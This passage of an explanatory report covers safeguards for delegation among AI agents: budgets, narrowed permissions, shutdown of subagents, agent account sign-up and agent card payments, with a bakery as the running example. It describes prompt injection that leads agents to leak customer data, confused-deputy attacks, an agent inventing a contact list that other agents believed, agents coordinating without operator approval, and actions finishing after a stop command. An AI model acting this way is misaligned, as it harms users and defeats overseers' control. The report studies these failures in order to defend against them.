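Crashes are harder to handle. Suppose the advertising subagent sends a $150 payment and crashes before it receives confirmation. If the main agent assumes the payment failed and gives a replacement subagent the full $250, the bakery could spend $650. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes keeping the $150 reserved until the outcome is known. Uncertain prices also tie up money. Khan's software sets aside a cautious estimate before each call to a language model, and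 its default estimate was four to six times the real cost.

Software outside the model has to enforce all these limits, because the model can misread a limit written in the subagent's instructions, and a malicious web page can override it. In Khan's program, an agent can't use a budget it has passed on, and code that tries to spend the budget twice won't compile. The locked counter did just as well in the tests, but a programmer has to remember to use the lock. For the bakery, a separate card limit for each subagent would be simpler, although the payment protocol described under consumer card payments doesn't cover one agent delegating to another.

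### Permissions broader than the task

Subagents often receive more access than their task requires. *EffGen* passes on all the parent's tools by default, which saves work and avoids failures caused by a missing tool. A bakery's advertising subagent needs only the advertising account and some photographs of cakes. If it inherits all the parent's tools, it can also read the customer list, send email and change the bakery's web address.

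An agent with access to a customer list might open a web page containing hidden instructions to email the list to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that the damage depends on what the agent has authority to do, not just on whether the model follows the instructions. An agent that cannot send email can't leak the list by email, even if it tries to follow the instructions.

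The usual remedy is to narrow authority at each step. In Muruaga's system, a subagent receives only the permissions that its parent has and its role needs. If the main agent can use only the advertising account, the customer list and the mailbox, and the advertising role needs the account and the photographs, the subagent gets only the account. Bans accumulate instead. If the owner has forbidden agents to send messages outside the business after reading customer data, every subagent inherits the ban and none can remove it. Software outside the model works out these permissions.

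A parent agent can give two subagents a permission it holds, such as viewing the cake photographs, without increasing anybody's access, but it has to divide its budget between them. If a rule checks only whether each subagent has more authority than its parent, a parent with a $500 limit could give both subagents $500 limits, allowing them to spend $1,000 in total.

An agent with narrow permissions can also ask a more powerful one to act for it. If the advertising subagent can't edit the site, for example, it might ask the site subagent to add a discount code. Reid and colleagues warn that language models are especially vulnerable to this "confused deputy" problem, because developers generally haven't trained them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. An agent might even start a new subagent that has a permission the agent itself lacks.

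For this reason Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking authority at every privileged action, particularly after a handover or delay. The site subagent's request to publish a discount would have to match something the owner had authorised, and a message from another agent wouldn't count as proof. The check also has to use current permissions. If the owner withdraws permission to advertise on Tuesday, a purchase on Wednesday should fail even though the task began on Monday. These checks are automatic, so they don't add to the prompts that people stop reading.

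*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how a chain of signed tokens could support such checks. Each agent signs the permission it passes on. Before each action, the verifier works back from the last token to the first, checking at each step that the signature is valid, that the permission did not grow and that nobody has withdrawn it. The verifier does this even if an earlier check succeeded. Rules can also limit the length of the chain. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a depth of zero means that an agent may act but not delegate, which would suit the bakery's picture subagent.

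Muruaga built the narrowing system and tested it in 99 simulated delegation chains, each two to eight steps long. Other tests assumed an attacker already controlled the model, and forced it to attempt an attack after its first legitimate tool call. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks, attempts to steal data succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system and never with it. A further check, which compares each action with the stated purpose of the task, cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%.

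The protection reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The system's own designer produced these results, assuming that nobody had compromised the software that enforces the limits. Narrowing an agent's permissions also cannot prevent a bad decision within them, such as spending the whole advertising budget on the wrong town.

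*Parallax* (2026) presents another working system, in which each subagent runs in isolation and gains no trust from being started by a trusted agent. Its parent chooses groups of tools for it, and it can't see which others exist. Several teams have reached similar designs, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that this agreement rests on a few early sources and is not a settled consensus.

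Narrowing the authority that agents pass to subagents works only when they pass it through the official route. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that many agent instances coordinated without their operator's approval in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

### Instructions that lose detail

Even with correct permissions, a subagent can do something its principal didn't want. Suppose the owner writes, "Advertise online ordering, but don't promise delivery outside town." The main agent tells the advertising subagent to promote online ordering and local delivery. That subagent asks another for a short advert about ordering cakes for delivery. The finished advert reads "Order online, we deliver", and somebody 50 miles away orders a cake. Each instruction was a fair summary of the one before, but the limit on delivery was lost. If each handover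 had a 90% chance of preserving such a condition, the condition would survive three handovers about 73% of the time.

A human designer might have asked how far the bakery delivers, but Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to ask such questions less often, because current models tend to comply with any request that doesn't break a clear safety rule. In a long chain of agents, each one can become "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". They want agents to question requests that are permissible but ambiguous, though they don't show how to train an agent to do this without asking constantly.

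Some evidence suggests that handovers cause problems. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, including withholding information and failing to ask for clarification. They also cite a study of planning, acting and reviewing agents working in a chain. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes.

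False information can spread in the same way. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a second agent to look the list up, the second created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for it over four days, though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. None of these agents was a subagent of another, but a subagent's report could mislead its parent just as easily.

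Reid and colleagues' main remedy is to replace free-text messages with forms. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with a blank field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask. For the bakery, "delivery area" could be a required field in every advertising task. But a form only helps with details that somebody thought to include, and few owners would anticipate them all.

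*SentinelAgent* (2026) proposes attaching the original purpose to the permission. Each permission token would contain a text description of the intent, the permitted actions, an expiry time and a cryptographic link to the previous token, and every chain would begin with a human user. An auditor could then compare the last action with the first request. The agent writing the advert could still misinterpret the owner's words, even if the link proves that nobody altered them. A simpler precaution is to give every subagent the owner's original message alongside its own instructions.

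### Subagents that keep running

If the owner notices the misleading advert and stops the main agent, the advertising subagent may continue. Reid and colleagues call such subagents orphaned. An orphaned subagent can keep spending and publishing while the owner believes everything has stopped because the main agent has.

Authority can also outlast the subagents. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list things that can survive a shutdown, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials derived from earlier ones. In their central example, the person in charge receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the original access token and sees the local program exit. All three are real, but a remote service has already accepted a message and can still act on it. At the bakery, this would be like a campaign that a subagent had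 scheduled for Friday.

Common standards don't solve this. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent connects them to one another. Zhu and Wang point out that cancellation under both is cooperative, so the other side tries to stop but doesn't guarantee that all the work has ended. This is partly unavoidable, since a remote service may no longer be able to withdraw an action.

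Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that in every one, at least one common kind of tool could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The tests involved individual tool actions, not whole subagents, but an agent whose own last action can finish after a stop command is unlikely to stop its subagents reliably. Some tools did stop cleanly, which suggests that better design can avoid the fault.

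Approval prompts can fail in a similar way when an agent does several things at once. Five of the six frameworks could pause an action for approval, but in all five, a parallel action could go ahead during the pause. If the bakery's agent asked for permission to replace the site while also sending customers an announcement, the owner could refuse the replacement and find that the announcement had already gone out. When Khan connected real models to the frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Those runs used tasks written to make the problem possible. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, which avoided it.

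Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which stopping an agent also sends a stop signal to all its subagents, and to theirs. They also recommend limiting how long each subagent can run, so that one that never receives the signal still stops, and capping how many can run at once. The time limit is the simplest of these for a small business. If the advertising subagent's access expires after an hour unless the main agent renews it, the subagent can use that access for at most an hour after the main agent stops, though a campaign it has already scheduled could still run.

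Zhu and Wang go further and try to prove that the stopped authority can't cause anything new. Their protocol first stops anyone from issuing further permissions under that authority. Every service that could still act then blocks requests that rely on the old permission and reports any work it had already accepted. The system declares the shutdown complete only when all the reports agree. If a service doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", no matter how long the system waits.

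The prototype gave the expected result in all 17 test cases. When the test only sent a cancellation, or only withdrew authority at the centre, a late action still got through. Adding the barrier stopped it. The method depends on outside services cooperating, but the tests used no real ones. The method also can't recover a payment that has already gone through.

Khan's solution is a separate gate between the agents and the outside world. The gate refuses actions after a cancellation and holds them during a pause. It blocked every failure Khan had measured in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. But it can only stop actions that pass through it, so a subagent with its own unmonitored connection to the advertising platform would bypass it.

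Stopping everything can also be the wrong response. Suppose the bakery and a florist use the same translation agent. If the bakery cancels its campaign, shutting down the agent would interrupt the florist's work. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing one delegation while preserving any work that another customer has authorised. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates the power to withdraw an agent's authority from the power to switch it off. Different parties may hold these powers. The bakery owner could end the translation agent's permission to act for the bakery, but only the agent's operator could shut it down.

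### Liability firebreaks

Technical limits don't determine who pays when something goes wrong far down a chain of agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the customer holds its direct supplier responsible and that supplier seeks compensation from its own supplier. In a long chain, the customer may struggle to find anyone who accepts responsibility, and an ordinary user can't reasonably be expected to audit an agent several steps away.

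One proposal is a "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance by contract at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the delegation chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. Firebreaks would be stricter for actions that cannot be undone, such as making financial trades or deleting a database.

Suppose the bakery's advertising subagent wants to hire an outside marketing agent, which will hire others. The marketing company could promise to cover any loss caused by its agent or that agent's subagents. If it won't, the bakery's agent has to ask the owner before proceeding. The owner then faces a single question with a clear consequence. That question is more like the plans people often reject than the commands they nearly always approve.

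An agent can meaningfully accept liability only if a person or company stands behind it. An outside marketing company has money and a reputation, and could buy insurance. The bakery's own subagents have neither money nor a reputation, so if one of them "accepts" liability, the loss still falls on the owner or perhaps on the software supplier. Within the bakery's own chain, only the second choice, to stop and ask, offers much protection.

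A firebreak at every handover would bring back the problem of excessive prompts. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn about alarm fatigue, and about including a person in the chain just to take the blame for outcomes that person can't control. Firebreaks therefore make most sense where authority leaves the principal's own agents or where an action is irreversible.

Tomašev and colleagues have proposed them but haven't built or tested one. The evidence from delegation systems covers permissions, budgets and stop commands, not whether companies would accept open-ended liability for other companies' agents. A marketing firm might charge more for accepting that liability than a $500 campaign is worth. The bakery owner can still use the other half of the idea without a contract, by telling the main agent to ask before it hires anyone outside.

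## Opening accounts without a sign-up form

Before the bakery's agent can put the ordering site online, somebody has to open an account with a hosting company. Until recently a person usually did this by filling in a form. Since April 2026 several companies have let agents open accounts themselves, with a person involved beforehand, afterwards or not at all.

### What the form did

Having to fill in a form and solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) slowed down anyone who wanted thousands of accounts. Clicking the link in a verification email tied the account to an address where the service could reach somebody. Ticking a box recorded that the customer had agreed to the terms.

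These were weak checks. Anyone can open a free mailbox under an invented name, and a CAPTCHA keeps out fewer programs now that agents can see and use a web page much as a person does. The form also hindered legitimate work. According to *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) from WorkOS, which sells login software, an agent refused by a service could either give up or ask its user to open a browser, create an account, generate an access key and paste it back.

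Hosting companies also have a commercial reason to drop the form. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque work for Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, they point out that many agents now run in the background with nobody there to click, and that an agent that gets stuck "may choose to deploy elsewhere". If they are right, a company that keeps its form will lose customers to competitors that don't, so no single host has much reason to keep this checkpoint.

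### The Cloudflare and Stripe protocol

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe launched a protocol that lets an agent open a Cloudflare account, buy a web address and publish a site. The agent works through Stripe Projects, which developers and agents control with typed commands. Cloudflare (2026) divides the process into discovery, authorisation and payment.

For discovery, the agent requests a machine-readable catalogue of services and chooses the ones the task needs, so the bakery owner doesn't have to know which companies offer them.

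Authorisation relies on the owner having signed in to Stripe, which attests to the owner's identity. If no Cloudflare account uses the owner's email address, Cloudflare creates one at once and returns a credential for the agent to use. If an account already exists, the owner sees a consent screen and has to approve the agent's access. Asking only existing customers for consent makes sense as protection against theft, since an existing account has something in it to steal, but it also means that a new business relationship can begin without a separate decision by the owner.

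The owner enters their card details once, and Stripe then creates a separate payment token for each provider (Mestci, 2026, *Stripe*). The token replaces the card details and is limited to certain uses. Stripe gives Cloudflare this token, so the agent never sees the card number.

The owner still has to sign in to Stripe, add a payment method for anything that isn't free, and accept the provider's terms. Stripe recommends signing in, connecting provider accounts and adding the card before the agent starts, so that browser windows don't interrupt it. The owner used to go through these steps at every new service, but can now do them once, before knowing which services the agent will choose.

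The requirement that a human accept the terms of service has weakened further. Cloudflare said at launch that humans "must accept Cloudflare's terms of service", but Stripe's tool has an option that lets a person or an agent accept a provider's terms without a prompt. Stripe uses this option in an example command that adds an analytics plan with all prompts turned off.

Stripe (2026) fills the gap by contract. Under its developer terms, deciding to add a service counts as accepting the provider's terms. Users are also responsible for whatever their agents do, except in the case of a technical error by Stripe. This includes transactions that the users never reviewed, that went beyond the agent's authority or that resulted from a hallucination. The terms allow only business and professional use, which includes the bakery's. Its owner would probably be bound by the host's terms without having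 seen them.

### A spending limit for each provider

By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider, so the most it can spend in total rises with every provider it adds. An online shop could plausibly use eight, for hosting, the web address, a database, customer logins, email, search, analytics and error monitoring. Together they could charge $800 while each stayed within its limit, which would put the bakery $300 over budget.

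The default limit may vary. Kernel, which supplies browsers for agents, warns its customers that the limit is "often $50". At that limit, eight providers could charge a total of $400.

Stripe also offers a "global" limit, but it is a default that applies to each provider separately. Stripe's documentation warns that a global limit of $100 allows three providers to charge a total of $300. An owner who missed the warning might enter the whole budget of $500 as the global limit, which would allow eight providers to charge a total of $4,000.

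| Limits the owner sets | Most that eight providers can charge in a month |
|---|---|
| None (default of $100 each) | $800 |
| "Global" limit of $500 | $4,000 |
| $60 for the host and $20 for each of the other seven | $200 |

The last row follows Stripe's advice to give each provider a limit and make the limits add up to the budget. The same method keeps a group of subagents within a shared budget. The row leaves $300 for advertising, which the owner has to control elsewhere because Stripe's catalogue lists no advertising platforms. The owner should also lower the global limit, because it applies to any ninth provider the agent adds.

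Stripe already reports spending across all providers in one place, so a single limit covering all of them looks feasible. Until Stripe offers one, the owner should also check whether the agent can change the existing limits, because agents use the same commands as people, and one of those commands sets the limits. A "deny" rule in the agent's own software could block that command.

The spending limit stops charges within a single provider. If an upgrade would exceed the limit, Prisma, a database company in the catalogue, rejects it before changing anything. Prisma also counts charges for extra usage against the limit. But a spending limit doesn't restrict free accounts, as in Zhu and Wang's case of the four free workers.

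### Registering with auth.md

WorkOS launched auth.md in May 2026 as an open protocol that any service can adopt without joining a payment company's catalogue. The service publishes a text file on its website with instructions for agents, including how to register, what permissions exist and where to find prices and terms. The service can accept any of three kinds of registration.

In one method, the company that runs the agent vouches for the user. The user agrees to share their identity with the service, and the company signs a short-lived statement that the agent is acting for that user. WorkOS's *For apps* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor as companies that might do this. The service checks that the company is one it trusts, that the signature is valid, and that the statement is meant for this service and hasn't expired or been used before. The statement must include a verified email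 address or phone number. The user must also have logged in with the company recently, by default within the past hour.

If the email address is new to the service, the service can create an account immediately. If the address belongs to an existing customer who hasn't linked their account to this agent company before, the customer has to sign in and confirm the link. WorkOS's *How an MCP client should tell your OAuth server who it is* (2026) explains that otherwise any trusted company could take over someone's account by asserting their address. Even with this check, an attacker who broke into a trusted company could misuse every link that its users had already approved.

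A service can instead give the agent a six-digit code to pass to the user with a link. The user must sign in on the service's own page and type the code there before the agent receives a credential. The sign-in page can still run a bot check, ask for a second proof of identity or show new terms. In the first version of auth.md, the user read the code back to the agent. WorkOS has since changed this in the open protocol, but *Agent Registration*, the documentation for its commercial product, still describes the older procedure. In both versions, a person has to sign in at the service before the agent gets full access.

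When an agent registers anonymously, it gives no name or email address and immediately receives a limited credential, which might let it read data but not change anything. A person can later use a code to claim the registration, which links it to them and widens the agent's permissions.

WorkOS suggests that a service accept at most five anonymous registrations an hour from one internet address and 100 an hour overall. These limits are meant to replace the accidental one that typing speed used to impose. But somebody with 20 internet addresses could easily use up the whole hourly allowance and shut out honest agents.

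Claiming a registration creates another risk, because someone may have copied the credential issued before the claim. WorkOS tells services to cancel the old access tokens when a person claims the registration. But its security notes, perhaps left over from the first version, warn that a thief could keep access and gain the wider permissions, yet treat replacing the credential as optional. A service that allows anonymous registration should always replace it.

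### Temporary accounts at Cloudflare

Cloudflare introduced its own way for agents to start anonymously on 19 June 2026, according to its *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026). When an agent tries to publish a site without logging in, Cloudflare's software shows a message about an option for temporary accounts. The agent repeats the command with that option, and the site goes live. Willison had a coding agent build a small tool to try this and found that the feature worked as advertised (*Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, 2026).

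The account lasts 60 minutes. According to Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, the agent receives a link that lets a person sign in and take ownership, and Cloudflare deletes the account if nobody finishes claiming it in time. Anyone with the link can use it, so if the bakery's agent posted it publicly, a stranger could take over the new site.

Before Cloudflare creates an account, the agent's computer has to solve a "proof of work", which is a long calculation. The example in Cloudflare's documentation requires 16 million steps, each of which depends on the one before, and would probably take an ordinary computer between a few seconds and half a minute. Cloudflare uses this instead of a CAPTCHA, which would try to keep programs out, and lets them in once they have done the calculation. The computing time could make a million accounts expensive but would hardly slow down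 somebody who wanted ten.

Cloudflare also limits how quickly anyone can create these accounts and what the accounts can do. A temporary site can have one small database and up to 1,000 files, and it appears under Cloudflare's web address, not the bakery's. That is enough for the owner to test an ordering page. But an hour is also long enough for a fraudster to collect passwords on a fake login page, and Cloudflare would have no customer name to follow up.

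How Cloudflare gets consent to terms depends on who requests the account. If another company's platform creates the account through Cloudflare's system, Cloudflare requires the platform to get the user's acceptance first. If an agent runs the command itself, Cloudflare's software prints a line beginning "Continuing means you accept", and perhaps only the agent will read it.

### Comparing the checkpoints

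The table compares the old form with its replacements by the four functions of a checkpoint.

| Way of opening an account | Identifies | Authorised by | Can pause or refuse | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up form | Whoever reads the mailbox | The person who submits it | CAPTCHA, email link, the service | Contact details and accepted terms |
| Cloudflare and Stripe | The user signed in to Stripe | The user, mostly in advance | The provider, the spending limit, and a consent screen for existing accounts | Account and payment records at Stripe and the provider |
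| auth.md, vouched identity | The user named by the agent's company | The user, at that company | The service, which can reject the statement | Log naming the company and user |
| auth.md, code | A user signed in at the service | The same user, by typing the code | The user, by withholding the code, or the service | Log naming the user |
| auth.md, anonymous start | Nobody until a person claims it | Nobody until a person claims it | Rate limits, narrow permissions, expiry | Log of the registration without a name |

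The code keeps all four functions and identifies the user at least as well as the old form did. But a background agent has to wait for somebody to type the six digits.

Vouching leaves identification to another company, so its value depends on how carefully that company checked. Stripe may know a paying customer quite well from the card, but a user who wants only free services doesn't need to add one and may have given Stripe little more than an email address. A fraudster could then use one false identity to open accounts at dozens of providers, instead of having to get past each provider's form as before.

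An anonymous start removes identification and authorisation until somebody claims the account, which may never happen. That is reasonable for a test page that disappears after an hour, but much less so for a service that can send email to strangers. WorkOS recommends requiring a code wherever data belongs to individual users, and restricting unclaimed agents to exploring. NHI Mgmt Group likewise advises services to treat an agent's first request as a policy decision, because under auth.md each service decides when an anonymous start is acceptable. Some services have no accounts and charge for each request, while a few risky products call for stricter checks of the customer's identity.

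### Whether the new credentials are safer

The designers' main defence is that people were already giving agents access in worse ways. An owner who pastes a password or a general access key into a chat gives the agent access to everything the key can open, often for as long as the key exists. The service can't easily tell the agent's actions from the owner's. WorkOS's *auth.md* promises credentials that are "auditable, expirable, revocable" and limited to certain permissions.

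This is a good argument about what happens once an account exists. If the bakery's agent leaks a token that expires in an hour and can only read the menu, little harm follows. WorkOS also lets the owner withdraw permission in one place. If the owner withdraws the agent's access at the company that vouched for them, that company can notify every service that accepted its statement. An owner who had pasted keys into eight services would have to cancel each key separately.

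The argument doesn't show that the agent should have opened the account. Even if the credential is narrow and well logged, the owner may never have wanted the account or read its terms.

Stripe Projects also has some of the old weaknesses. It writes working credentials as plain text to a file on the user's computer. Other accounts on that computer can't read the file, but an agent running as the user can. Stripe also keeps its access to a provider account until the user removes the link, so the bakery owner would have to remember to do that after the site was finished.

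### Adoption and the return of approval

Stripe's catalogue reached 49 providers in June 2026, when Banna announced 16 new ones in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. It now lists more than 60, but not Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Banna, who leads the product at Stripe, also reported that agents make 70% of certain requests through Stripe's command-line software. That figure covers the software as a whole, so it doesn't show how many accounts agents open.

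Adoption of auth.md is harder to judge. Lumar (2026), which tracks standards for agents, listed version 0.6.0 in late August and named three live services besides WorkOS, but found no independent count of adopters. Counting published files would overstate support. According to its *auth.md*, Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their data has leaked, doesn't accept anonymous registration, codes or vouched identities, so agents have to use an older login system. WorkOS's commercial product supports codes and anonymous starts, but its documentation doesn't list vouched identity.

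Stripe has restored some human approval in a version it is privately testing for platforms, such as website builders, that open accounts for their own users. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* tells these platforms to get fresh approval before connecting a provider, adding a service or raising a spending limit. For anything paid, the platform should show the price, terms and limit, ask again if any of them change before the purchase, and record who approved them and when. Stripe also forbids coding agents from calling this system directly, and may require the account owner's legal name, date of birth and a code sent by email.

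For the bakery, such a prompt would restore most of what the sign-up form did and show the price more clearly. But Stripe also wants fresh approval for routine changes, including replacing a credential or removing a service. An owner who has to approve all of those may have stopped reading the prompts by the time the agent asks to open an account with a new company.

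## Consumer card payments: from approving purchases to signing instructions in advance

Online card payments are designed for a person who decides to buy at the moment of payment. The bank looks for signs that the cardholder is paying, and the shop keeps the order as evidence that the customer wanted the goods. If the customer later objects, both can point to the click that placed the order. When an AI agent pays, the person may have decided days earlier, or may never have considered that specific purchase.

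Companies have responded in two ways. With OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, the agent shops and fills in forms, but the person still approves the payment. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, also lets a person move this checkpoint to before the shopping starts, by signing instructions that allow the agent to pay later without asking.

### ChatGPT Wallet

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for its personal agents, called dots. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details, and that each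 approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that the token works in a shop's existing checkout and the charge goes to the real card. The shop's fraud filters may still block the order, and some shops refuse agents altogether. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the first release is limited to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US.

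This design keeps all four functions of a checkpoint, and it probably identifies the buyer better than the old form did. Anyone who had copied a card number could type it into a website, but a fingerprint check ties the approval to whoever set up the phone. The fingerprint check can't show that the person read the total, though evidence on approval prompts suggests that people are more likely to read "1,000 flyers, $58" than a shell command.

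Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods, rather than approve each one. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, welcomes the change in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just "a faster checkout button".

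That argument is weaker for a bakery that buys something once a week, because it loses only a few seconds a week to the fingerprint check. The check is a real obstacle only when the agent has to buy while the owner is asleep or busy, for example when concert tickets go on sale or a supplier briefly cuts its prices.

OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, also asked users to confirm each step, and its payment tokens worked only for specific merchants and amounts, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI discontinued it in March 2026. Quartz (2026) attributes the small number of participating merchants partly to a 4% fee on each sale, so the shutdown isn't good evidence that shoppers disliked confirming their purchases.

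### Limits set by the user

In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced an arrangement to connect OpenAI's agents to Visa's payment system. In one possible use, OpenAI's coding agents would buy computing and software services by themselves, within limits the user sets. But Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the companies didn't yet know exactly what this would look like for users.

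Quartz reported that banks and merchants worried that agents would overspend, buy the wrong things or make purchases that customers later disputed. A spending limit on a payment token works well against overspending, because the card network can refuse a charge of $301 on a token limited to $300. It does little to prevent wrong purchases, because a bank usually sees the shop and the amount but not the items bought. Resolving disputes depends on what records exist. A Visa executive told Fortune (2026) that the company was changing both its tokens and how it captures purchase data.

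Mastercard has a plan that comes close to the bakery's case. In its example, Fortune reports, a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a launch campaign. For such a limit to work across many shops and banks, they must all interpret it the same way and be able to verify that the customer set it. AP2 is a public attempt to make that possible.

### The five roles in AP2

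AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. Suppose the bakery's agent needs to order 1,000 flyers to advertise the new ordering site.

| Role | Job | In the bakery's order |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, fills the cart and carries out the purchase | The bakery's agent |
| Merchant | Signs the final cart and supplies the goods | The printer |
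| Credential provider | Holds the user's payment methods and releases a payment token | The owner's digital wallet |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this cart and processes the payment | The printer's payment company |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are about to authorise and obtains their consent | A screen on the owner's phone |

The card network and the bank that issued the card also take part.

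The trusted surface is the only one of the five roles that must not use a language model. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. If a language model also produced the approval screen, the same injected text could change both what the agent buys and what the owner sees. For the same reason, every check in the protocol has to run in ordinary program code, even in roles that an agent otherwise handles.

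One company may fill several or all of these roles. The agent's supplier could also run the approval screen and hold the owner's cards. The printer and the bank would then do most of the independent checking.

AP2 offers two ways to establish that the owner consented. The agent's supplier can sign the mandate on the owner's behalf, but shops then have to trust that supplier. Or the owner can sign with a digital credential from a separate issuer, which works with many agents. The separate credential better fits DeBardeleben's principle that whatever proposes an action shouldn't be its only approver, but somebody must first issue these credentials to ordinary customers.

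### Checkout mandates and payment mandates

Every AP2 purchase uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the customer is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. This split means companies that only handle the money don't see what is in the cart.

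Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed cart. Any change to the cart produces a different code, so a thief who stole the payment mandate for the flyers couldn't use it to pay for a television.

Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one finished cart at one price. An open mandate lists the conditions that a future cart must meet. Merchants and credential providers always receive a closed mandate. If the agent approved the final cart instead of the owner, the merchants and credential providers also receive the open mandate that allowed it to do so.

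### A purchase with the owner present

If the owner is available, the order for flyers goes like this:

1. The agent asks the printer for 1,000 flyers. The printer prepares a cart at $58 and signs it.
2. The agent chooses a card from the owner's wallet and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the owner the cart and the amount. The owner approves with a fingerprint, which produces two signed, closed mandates.
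4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the printer, which confirms that the cart hasn't changed.
6. The printer's payment company checks that the token belongs to that cart and takes the payment. It returns a signed receipt, and so does the printer.

This resembles ChatGPT Wallet, with signatures added so that other companies can verify each step. The owner sees the exact price, so they don't need to set a limit. The bank or the printer can also require another check, such as a confirmation in the owner's banking app.

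### A purchase with the owner absent

Suppose instead that the owner thinks $58 is too much and expects a sale. They tell the agent to buy 1,000 flyers from this printer for at most $50, by 6 pm on Friday.

The agent first states its interpretation of the owner's request. It then drafts two open mandates, which the trusted surface shows to the owner. The owner approves them with a fingerprint and goes back to baking. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so only the agent can use them.

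On Thursday the price falls to $48. The agent obtains a signed cart from the printer, writes the closed mandates and signs them with its key. It sends each closed mandate with the matching open one, so the recipient can check the purchase against the owner's conditions.

| Owner's condition | Where it appears | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| At most $50 | Payment mandate | The wallet, and the card network if it takes part |
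| Only this printer | Both mandates | The printer and the wallet |
| 1,000 flyers | Checkout mandate | The printer |
| By 6 pm on Friday | Expiry time of both mandates | Each company that receives a mandate |

The wallet is well placed to enforce the price limit because it has no stake in the sale and can refuse to release a token. It must also enforce the condition on the seller, since a dishonest printer could ignore that it isn't on the list. But only the printer checks the item, because the wallet receives the amount and the hash, not the order details. If the printer's software accepts a cart with 100 flyers instead of 1,000, the buyer will probably not notice the mistake until the box arrives.

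The agent and the owner decide how soon a mandate expires. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last an hour. The bakery's mandate has to last for days because the agent is waiting for a sale, and somebody who hijacked the agent could misuse the mandate until it expires.

The documentation is also inconsistent about how to write amounts. It defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50, and it gives a budget as 1,000.00 without specifying dollars or cents. If the bakery's agent wrote 5,000 to mean $50 and a wallet read the number as dollars, the limit would be $5,000.

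A merchant or wallet that can't tell whether the cart meets a condition can return an error that sends the final cart to the absent owner for approval. If the print shop had only glossy flyers on sale, for instance, its software could ask the owner instead of guessing. Anyone checking a mandate must also reject it if it contains a type of condition they don't recognise. These rules let other companies restore the pause for the owner's approval, though a shop that wants the sale has little reason to ask.

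### Who can stop an open mandate from being reused

If the owner had listed two printers as acceptable, a faulty or hijacked agent could accept a $48 cart from each and sign for both under the same open mandate. Each purchase would pass every check in the table, and the bakery would pay $96 for twice as many flyers as it wanted.

Once a shopping agent has presented an open mandate, AP2 forbids it from doing so again unless it receives a signed receipt showing that the first attempt failed. But this rule depends on the shopping agent to follow it, and AP2 treats that agent as a potential attacker.

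Ordinary code around the language model can enforce the rule. AP2 suggests that this code could hold the agent's signing key and check each mandate before signing it. The model then can't sign a second purchase, even if it follows instructions on a malicious page. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the whole program rather than just the model, or if the supplier never built the code.

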